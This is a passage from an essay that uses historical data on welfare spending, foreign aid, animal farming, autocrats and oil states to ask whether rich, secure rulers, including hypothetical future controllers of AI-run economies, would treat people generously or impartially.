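| United States | 0.6% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 19.4% |
| Sweden | 0.9% | 2.6% | 10.8% | 26.3% |
| Japan | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4.1% | 21.3% |

The OECD's *Social spending* reports that member countries, most of them rich, spent an average of about 20.5% of GDP on social programs in 2022. Lindert finds that private and religious charity almost always came to less than 1% of national income between 1500 and 1820, so governments did not simply take over what charities had been doing. Richer countries also tend to spend a larger share today, with a correlation of 0.77 across 70 countries.

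Someone who gave a fixed share of his income would not behave like this. But much of the spending is closer to insurance than to generosity, because voters pay for hospitals and pensions they expect to use themselves. In the United States in 2010, 8.0% of GDP went to health, 6.7% to old-age benefits, and 0.7% to family and welfare benefits. The spending still redistributes some income, since most of the money that moves between income groups remains a net transfer after taxes.

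The timing also counts against wealth as the main cause. Britain spent an unusually high 2.7% of GDP on its poor in 1820, then cut poor relief to 0.8% by 1890, although the country had become much richer. American spending rose from 0.6% to 6.2% of GDP in the 1930s, during the Depression. China spent about 8% of GDP in both 1980 and 2010, though incomes there multiplied in between.

*Explaining the Rise of Social Transfers Since 1880* (Lindert, 2004) attributes the rise mainly to democracy. The four other important causes it identifies are income growth, ageing populations, globalisation and changes in how much affinity middle-income voters felt with other groups. For the early decades, Our World in Data's *The Rise Of Social Spending (1880-1930)* quotes Lindert's conclusion that income growth mattered less than democracy, demography and religion.

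Democracy can't be the only route, because the Soviet Union spent 18% of GDP on social programmes in 1960, more than Britain or the United States. But Soviet rulers did depend on their people's work.

### Foreign aid

Foreign aid is a better test of impartiality because its recipients can't vote in the countries that pay for it. Development Initiatives calculates in *Investments to End Poverty 2018* that donor countries' combined income grew more than sixfold after inflation between 1960 and 2017, while their aid only quadrupled. The table also includes a 1996 figure from The Minnesota Daily's *Aid to developing world falls further, though private investment helps* and recent OECD figures.

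| Year | Aid as a share of donors' national income |
|---|---|
| 1960 | just over 0.5% |
| 1970 | 0.33% |
| 1996 | 0.25% |
| 2017 | 0.31% |
| 2024 | 0.34% |
| 2025 | 0.26% |
| 2026 (projected) | 0.23% |
| 2028 (projected) | 0.21% |

(The method of counting loans changed in 2018, and the projections use the older method, which gives 0.25% for 2025.)

Some of the decline before 2017 came from new donors, which give less. But even the original group gave the same share in 2017 as in 1970, despite nearly half a century of economic growth.

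OECD (2026) reports that aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest drop on record. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) attributes three quarters of the fall to the United States, which cut its aid by 56.9%. Donors cut aid even though their economies grew by 1.7% that year. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) projects a further fall of 6.9% in 2026. It describes the cuts as policy choices, because aid would have risen by 1.4% if donors had kept giving the same share of national income. Aid for malaria control may fall by as much as 60% between 2024 and 2026.

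Friedman's theory fits the record of foreign aid poorly. Aid grew by 38% across the oil shocks of 1973 to 1979, early in the stagnation that he blames for America's loss of generosity. It also grew by 4% in 2020, when donors' economies shrank by about as much. The only earlier three-year decline on record followed the end of the Cold War. A recession in the early 1990s may have contributed, but donors had also lost a reason to use aid to win allies. If that was the main cause, becoming safer made rich countries less generous to poor ones.

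Donors don't choose recipients mainly by need either. In 2025, Ukraine received $44.9 billion from these countries and the European Union's institutions (much of it in loans), while the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. In 2016, the countries where three quarters of the world's poorest people lived got 35% of the aid that Development Initiatives could trace to particular countries.

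A few countries give far more. Norway gave 1.03% of its income in 2025, Luxembourg 0.99%, Sweden 0.85% and Denmark 0.72%, while the United States gave roughly 0.1%. All five countries are rich and none was fighting for survival, so something other than wealth must explain most of the tenfold difference between Norway and the United States.

### Farmed animals

Animals have even less influence than foreigners. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in their Forethought essay that factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year, including about 200 million chickens a day.

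Growth is a large part of the reason, because people who can afford more meat usually buy it. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, China's annual meat supply rose from less than 5 kilograms per person in the early 1960s to more than 60. The figure for the United States is well over 100. India's is still under 10, partly because many Indians avoid meat for religious reasons, so values can restrain consumption. But in most countries, rising wealth has increased demand for meat more than it has increased concern for the animals.

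There is some evidence that this changes at high incomes. In *Are We Approaching Peak Meat Consumption?* (2021), Clare Whitton and colleagues compared 35 countries between 2000 and 2019 and found that meat consumption rose with income up to about $40,000 per person and then stopped rising. This is weak evidence of concern for animals, because people may have had as much meat as they wanted or worried about their health. Many also switched from beef to chicken. It takes well over a hundred chickens to provide as much meat as one steer, so people who make that switch can eat less meat and still cause many more animal deaths.

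Laws are better evidence of concern, since they impose costs for the animals' sake. The European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens from 2012. In 2018 about 63% of Californian voters backed a law requiring more space for hens, pigs and calves. But these reforms add little to the price of food. In 2022 about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming over 25 years, though the Swiss are among the richest people in the world and had banned battery cages decades earlier.

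Concern for animals probably rises in some rich countries, but so far people there have been willing to pay only for small improvements. Abundance could help by making larger improvements cheap. If factories could grow meat without animals at no extra cost, a controller who only slightly disliked cruelty could end animal farming, though he would still have to care about animals enough to give the order.

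### Protest, labour and pressure to conform

The four records suggest that something besides wealth caused much of the change. One candidate is pressure from the people who were excluded. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that European elites shared the vote because they feared revolution. If so, that fear partly explains Lindert's finding about democracy, since the poor used their new votes to win benefits. Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom. They rose in 1791 in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, and overthrew slavery there, and a large revolt in Jamaica began less than two years before Parliament voted for emancipation.

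Another possible explanation is the value of free, educated workers. Oded Galor and Omer Moav propose in *Das Human-Kapital* (2006) that factory owners supported public schooling because they needed skilled labour. Early budgets fit this explanation. In 1910 Germany spent 2.7% of GDP on public education and 0.6% on all other social programmes, and the United States spent 1.4% and 0.6%. The later growth of the welfare state fits it less well, because spending grew fastest on pensions, which go to people who no longer work but still vote.

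Outside pressure also changed values. The Mormon Church had made polygamy part of its religion, but after intense pressure from the American government, its president announced in 1890 that he had received a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this as an example of people conforming first and believing later. They also mention the countries that gave up slavery under British pressure, and the spread of democratic values in Germany and Japan after the Second World War.

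All three causes depend on the powerful needing or fearing other people. A sole ruler whose machines did both the work and the policing would have no strikes or revolts to fear and nothing to gain from educating his subjects. Several rival controllers might still put pressure on one another.

Beings who can't speak for themselves would be worse off, because these causes wouldn't help them even in a democracy. Besides chickens and digital minds that don't complain, MacAskill and Moorhouse mention people who will exist only if somebody decides to create them. On many moral views, it matters a great deal whether controllers create these people, but they can't object if they are never created.

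For such beings, progress would have to come from sympathy and argument, as in Singer's account. British abolition shows that these can win broad public support. In 1792 nearly 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, and hardly any of them stood to gain from ending it. But the campaigners had help from people such as Olaudah Equiano, who described his own enslavement in a bestselling book. Animals have had only human advocates. Singer argued for them in *Animal Liberation* in 1975, and people now kill several times as many animals each year as they did then.

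More reasoning might still change that, but it might not lead everyone to the same view. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. They think humanity has done very little of this reflection so far. They also warn against treating movement towards today's values as progress, because people learned those values from the same history they are judging. Someone who thinks that more happy lives make the world better could count the shift to smaller families as a great moral loss, yet lists of how growth has changed people's values rarely include it.

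## How secure rulers with ample resources have treated people

Some kings and dictators ruled for decades without voters or courts to restrain them, and a few had more money than their households could ever use. They are the nearest historical match to controllers. If wealth and safety make people kind, these rulers' subjects should have been among the first to benefit.

Political scientists have two main theories of how such rulers behave, and neither assumes that the rulers care about anybody. Both have implications for a ruler who no longer needs his subjects, and a future controller might not need them if machines did all the work.

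### Why selfish rulers look after people

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson asks why people in 1920s China preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily all the time to bandits who robbed them and left. He argues that roving bandits take whatever they find, so people have little reason to produce anything. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more by taking only a share, because people will keep working for the rest. He also profits from keeping them safe, and Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

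Suppose the ruler collects a third of any increase in his subjects' income. A dollar he spends on schools pays for itself only if it raises their income by at least $3. He will build a school that raises their income by $5 for each dollar spent but not one that raises it by $2, although his subjects would gain from both.

Security makes this ruler behave better. If he expects to fall within a year, he gains by seizing any property worth more than a year's tax on it, but if he expects to reign for decades, he gains by protecting property, because people who feel safe invest more and he can tax the proceeds. Olson thinks subjects therefore have good reason to mean it when they say "long live the king". An immortal controller without rivals could plan even further ahead, but that would help people only while he gained from their work. If machines produced nearly everything, and a dollar spent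 on schools added one cent to output, he would have no selfish reason to build any.

The other theory starts from the people a ruler needs to keep him in power. Bueno de Mesquita, who developed it with three colleagues, summarises it in *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (2007). The selectorate is everyone with some say in who leads, and the winning coalition is the part whose support the leader needs. Say a ruler has $1 billion to spend on keeping their support. If he needs 1,000 army officers, he can give each of them $1 million. If he needs 10 million voters, he can give each only $100, so he does better to spend the money on things everyone uses, such as roads and hospitals. A ruler with a small coalition can neglect everybody outside it. Because his supporters would lose so much by changing sides, he doesn't have to spend the whole budget on them and can use the rest as he likes.

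If machines staffed the army and the police, the coalition that keeps a ruler in power might shrink to a few engineers or nobody. The theory would then predict very little about how the ruler spent his money, because he would owe it to no one. Bueno de Mesquita accepts that a ruler with money to spare can do good with it, and names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as examples. He thinks Mao Zedong and Fidel Castro also wanted to help the poor but had disastrous ideas about how to do it. He considers looters such as Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines more typical.

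Evidence for the theory is mixed. Critics who re-examined its statistical tests found that coalition size often didn't predict what leaders did, or predicted the opposite of what the theory implies. More recently, *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, reports that the longer leaders stay in power, the fewer public goods and freedoms they provide, and the larger the share of private rewards in what they hand out. If rulers grew kinder as they became established, we would expect the opposite trend, although a long reign isn't necessarily a secure one.

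### One king, two countries

Leopold II became king of Belgium in 1865. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, which he ruled with almost no restraint while a constitution limited his power in Belgium.

In Belgium, Leopold II needed the cooperation of an elected parliament, though at first only 137,000 of nearly six million people could vote. He backed large public works, wider voting rights and an 1889 law that barred children under 12 from working. In the Congo, which he never visited, he needed only an armed force whose members earned commissions on the rubber they collected. They beat, maimed and killed people who missed their quotas, and cut off hands as proof of how many supposed rebels they had killed. The population may have fallen by as much as ten million, though nobody had counted it beforehand, and many of the deaths came from disease and hunger.

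Bueno de Mesquita concludes that Leopold's rule in the Congo shows more of what he wanted than his rule in Belgium, because he chose how to govern the Congo but inherited Belgium's constitution. Leopold may instead have governed them differently because he cared about Belgians and despised Africans. Bueno de Mesquita answers this objection by comparing him with Mobutu Sese Seko, who took over the same territory in 1965 and ruled it for 32 years. Mobutu was Congolese, but he too relied on a small group of supporters, enriched himself and left most people poor. The comparison shows that misrule doesn't require racism, but not that racism made no difference to Leopold, whose rule killed far more people than Mobutu's.

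The Congo is a harder case for Olson, since Leopold's income depended on Congolese workers and he should have wanted to keep them alive. But wild rubber would be very profitable only until plantations elsewhere matured, so he had a roving bandit's reason to take what he could quickly. He also had a motive for cruelty because he wanted labour from people who refused to give it. A controller with machines would lack that motive, though he might still let people starve.

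Leopold was fairly generous to Belgium with money he had taken by force from the Congo. He spent some of the profits on monuments and public buildings in Belgium, and in 1900 he gave the Belgian state many of his estates.

### Oil money

Oil income is more like the income a controller would get from machines than rubber income is, because a small workforce, often foreign, can produce most of a government's revenue. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had kept the same ruler since then. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan African average.

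Teodoro Obiang, Equatorial Guinea's president, could have saved many of those children cheaply. Basic health care costs about $100 per person a year in a poor country, or just over 1% of what his country was receiving. Meanwhile, according to American prosecutors, his son acquired assets worth more than $300 million, including a crystal-covered glove that had belonged to Michael Jackson, on an official salary of less than $100,000.

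So Obiang was unwilling to pay a price of about 1%. But in the earlier example of an economy a million times larger than today's, a good life for everyone cost only 0.007% of output. The same share of Equatorial Guinea's resource income would have been 56 cents per person, which Obiang might have agreed to give. His record is still strong evidence against the idea that rich rulers give away most of what they have.

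Oman did little better than Equatorial Guinea until its ruler was in danger. In 1968, after the discovery of oil, Sultan Said bin Taimur gave 75% of his budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because they "educated the people". Left-wing rebels in the south were gaining ground, and by 1970 armed groups threatened the rest of the country too. That July, Said's son Qaboos overthrew him with British support. Enrolment rose from 750 to 10,000 pupils by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 by 1973. British records show that Qaboos thought his state needed rapid development to stay stable.

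Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern worldwide. Fifteen years after a mass movement tried to take over the central government of an oil-rich country, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than in comparable oil states without such a threat. Access to health care and education also became more equal. They found no consistent improvement in countries without much oil, or where the rebels only wanted to secede. The effect seems to depend on left-wing movements, which are the most likely to demand that rulers share the money. Rebellions don't happen at random, so some other difference between these countries could explain part of the result.

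On this evidence, fear made oil-rich rulers spend more on their people, whereas according to premise 5, safety should make them care more. But the Omani government had defeated the rebels by 1976 and kept providing generous services afterwards. Perhaps Qaboos had come to value the services, or perhaps he expected unrest if he took them away. Only the first reason would still apply to a controller whose machines could put down any revolt.

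Norway shared its oil wealth without a rebellion. It had been a stable democracy for decades when companies found oil there in 1969, and its government has since saved more than $1.7 trillion in a fund, over $300,000 for each Norwegian. This is better evidence about voters than about rulers, since the people who benefit from the fund also elect the government that manages it. Other democracies have had varied results. Masi and Ricciuti, in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, call the effect of oil on existing democracies ambiguous. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that Guyana's enormous recent oil discoveries have not fundamentally changed its politics.

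### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are the clearest examples of how a ruler can be generous without being impartial. Their citizens pay no income tax and get free schooling and health care, and many have well-paid government jobs. In January 2011 the emir of Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and more than a year of free basic food. That September Qatar raised civil servants' pay by 60%. The Emirates offer grants of up to $19,000 to help citizens of modest means get married. The Kuwaiti and Qatari gifts came in the year of the Arab uprisings, so fear may have been a motive here too.

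Noncitizens make up about two thirds of the population in Kuwait and nearly nine tenths in Qatar and the Emirates. Under the Gulf's sponsorship system, a migrant worker's right to stay depends on his employer, and many employers have used that power to withhold wages or confiscate passports. Since 2021 Qatar has had a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month (about $275), plus food and housing. The country's investment fund holds well over $1 million for each citizen. Doubling the minimum wage for two million workers would cost less than $7 billion a year, or about 3% of national output.

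Qatar's rulers introduced a minimum wage and let migrant workers change jobs without their employer's permission after years of foreign criticism over preparations for the 2022 World Cup. The treatment of other excluded groups has also often improved under pressure, but a controller of the whole future would have no foreign critics to apply it.

The economist Glen Weyl partly defends the Gulf states in *The Openness-Equality Trade-Off in Global Redistribution* (2018), arguing that they do more per person to reduce world inequality than rich democracies do, because they admit so many poor workers, who can earn several times what they would at home. Poor people may gain more from a job on harsh terms than from a country that treats its residents well but keeps them out. But the Gulf states admit these workers because they need the labour, so this benefit would disappear if machines became cheaper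 than migrants.

Gulf rulers have also given large amounts of foreign aid. The World Bank calculated in *Arab Development Assistance* (2010) that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the Emirates together gave an average of 1.5% of their national income between 1973 and 2008, several times the share that rich democracies give. Most of this aid went to other Arab countries. In 2013 the Emirates gave about 1.3%, more than any other country, but most of it went to Egypt, where the army had just removed an Islamist government that the Emirates' rulers regarded as a threat.

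### Oil and the survival of autocracies

Oil gives rulers security as well as money. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews hundreds of studies on the "resource curse", the harm that natural wealth can do to a country, and concludes that oil makes autocracies last longer. One work it covers combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a clear negative effect on democracy. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy.

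Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this view in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil states might be autocratic for older reasons, such as their history or culture, so Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself over time. They found no sign that oil kept countries from becoming democratic.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies about as often as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers. The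 ratio rose to five when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers.

The timing suggests that oil protected autocrats only once their governments collected the money. The effects of AI income could likewise depend on whether it goes to companies or to the state. The strength of a country's existing institutions may also matter. Research described by the University of Sussex followed 1,255 leaders in 158 countries from 1950 to 2010 and found that giant oil discoveries made leaders less likely to lose power only where democracy was weak.

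These studies measure whether autocracies survive, not how they treat people. Still, some hopes about future controllers depend on the idea that rulers who feel safe will be willing to share power, and oil-rich autocrats have mostly not shared it.

### Whether rulers repress less when they feel safe

A secure ruler might at least stop hurting people. *State Repression and Political Order* (Davenport 2007) reviews research in which leaders weigh the benefits of repression against its drawbacks. Repression here includes spying and bans as well as torture and killing. The most consistent finding in this research is that governments respond to challenges with repression, which Davenport calls the "law of coercive responsiveness". Davenport and Loyle say in *The States Must Be Crazy* that forty years of research have found that dissent always increases repression. In Eibl and Hertog's data, too,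 repression rose after rebellions, even where rulers also spent more on welfare.

If threats cause repression, a controller whom nobody could challenge would have little reason to torture anyone. This supports the weak conclusion, but only if repression ends when the threat does. Christian Davenport and Benjamin Appel studied 250 spells of severe repression between 1976 and 2006 for *The Death and Life of State Repression*, and they describe repression as slow to change once it has begun. In *Book Talk* (2022), an interview about the book, they explain that leaders may weigh the drawbacks at the start but then listen only to a small circle and dismiss information that contradicts their beliefs. Economic sanctions, military intervention and international criticism did little to end these spells. Moving to democracy did much more, but a ruler who wanted to keep sole power would not do that.

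Rulers also see threats that hardly exist. Stalin had defeated every organised rival in the Soviet Union by 1937, yet his police shot about 680,000 people that year and the next. A controller might also be safe only because he watched everyone constantly and banned all opposition. These are repression by Davenport's definition, so he would have to keep repressing people to stay safe.

### Generous absolute rulers

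A few absolute rulers resemble the controller that optimists imagine. One is Ashoka, who ruled most of the Indian subcontinent in the third century BC. In his inscriptions he regrets conquering the region of Kalinga, where he says 100,000 people died. He also says he provided medical care for people and animals, in neighbouring kingdoms as well as his own. Few rulers since have claimed to care so widely. However, the inscriptions are his own account, and in them he attributes his change to remorse over the war rather than to wealth or safety. He also warned the forest peoples on his borders that he could still punish them.

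Jigme Singye Wangchuck, who became king of Bhutan in 1972, gave up most of his power voluntarily and persuaded reluctant subjects to accept an elected parliament. Around 1990, his government also drove roughly 100,000 Nepali-speaking people out of the country.

Examples of generous rulers show that power doesn't make everyone selfish, but they can't show how common such rulers are. A reader could conclude that absolute rulers are kind by picking Ashoka, or cruel by picking Stalin. Historians also know most about rulers who left monuments and flattering inscriptions.

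In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied all 57 national leaders in their data who died in office from illness or accidents, rather than picking examples. Because the timing of such deaths has little to do with a leader's policies, a change in economic growth afterwards suggests that the leader personally made a difference. They found such changes after the deaths of autocrats but not clearly after those of democratic leaders. Growth is a poor measure of kindness, but if the result also holds for how rulers treat people, a future with one controller would depend heavily on who that person was and would be less predictable than a future with many voters.

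### What past rulers lacked

None of these rulers was as safe as premise 1 requires. Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 and found that insiders had removed about two thirds of them in coups (*The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, 2012). Some of the looting therefore served to keep these rulers in power. Mobutu had to keep paying the people around him, and Bueno de Mesquita argues that Mobutu fell once they learned he was dying and could no longer provide for them. A controller guarded by machines would not have to buy anyone's loyalty, so he would have more to give away and one less reason to steal.

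Past rulers also had plenty of uses for their money. Olson points out that rulers' palaces cost their subjects less than their pursuit of armies, prestige and territory did. A sole controller of everything would have no neighbours to fight, though several controllers might each want what the others had. The Gulf monarchies have come nearest to having more than they can use, but even they worry about powerful neighbours and the end of their oil income. History may therefore understate how generous future controllers would be. There is less reason to think it understates how impartial they would be, since Qatar could have doubled its migrants' minimum wage without becoming noticeably poorer or less safe.

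### AI revenue and oil revenue

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could free many governments from needing their people, as oil has freed some. They say governments and companies look after ordinary people because people produce income that governments can tax and companies can profit from, and because people can vote or rebel against those in charge. If AI replaced human labour, the first reason would disappear. Drago's earlier post of the same name quotes Laine's prediction that this would reduce "the incentives for society to care about humans" while entrenching those who already hold power.

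Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than that of oil. Oil states still need some workers, and many of them are building other industries because they know the oil won't last. AI might need no workers and would keep improving. They also doubt that a rebellion could frighten rulers into sharing, as one did in Oman, because AI could detect plots early and armed drones could defeat an uprising. Governments that wanted to support people out of AI profits might fear falling behind rivals that didn't.

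A change in where governments get their money is one sign to watch for. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied about 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to dominate budgets in the same way, governments would have much less financial reason to care whether their citizens were healthy or educated.

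Drago and Laine's argument is about self-interest, so both it and the cheap altruism argument can be correct. A controller who gained nothing from people might still support them because he cared about them slightly and it cost him almost nothing. But today's rulers have several reasons to treat people decently, and in the world Drago and Laine describe, concern for others would be the only one left. Obiang's subjects came close to depending on his concern alone, because he had oil and didn't need their work.

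Drago and Laine propose two ways to avoid the curse. One is to develop the economy so that people remain useful to those in power, which becomes harder as machines improve. The other is to build strong democratic institutions before the money arrives. Norway adopted its constitution 155 years before it found oil, whereas Obiang had already held power for more than a decade when large-scale production began in Equatorial Guinea.
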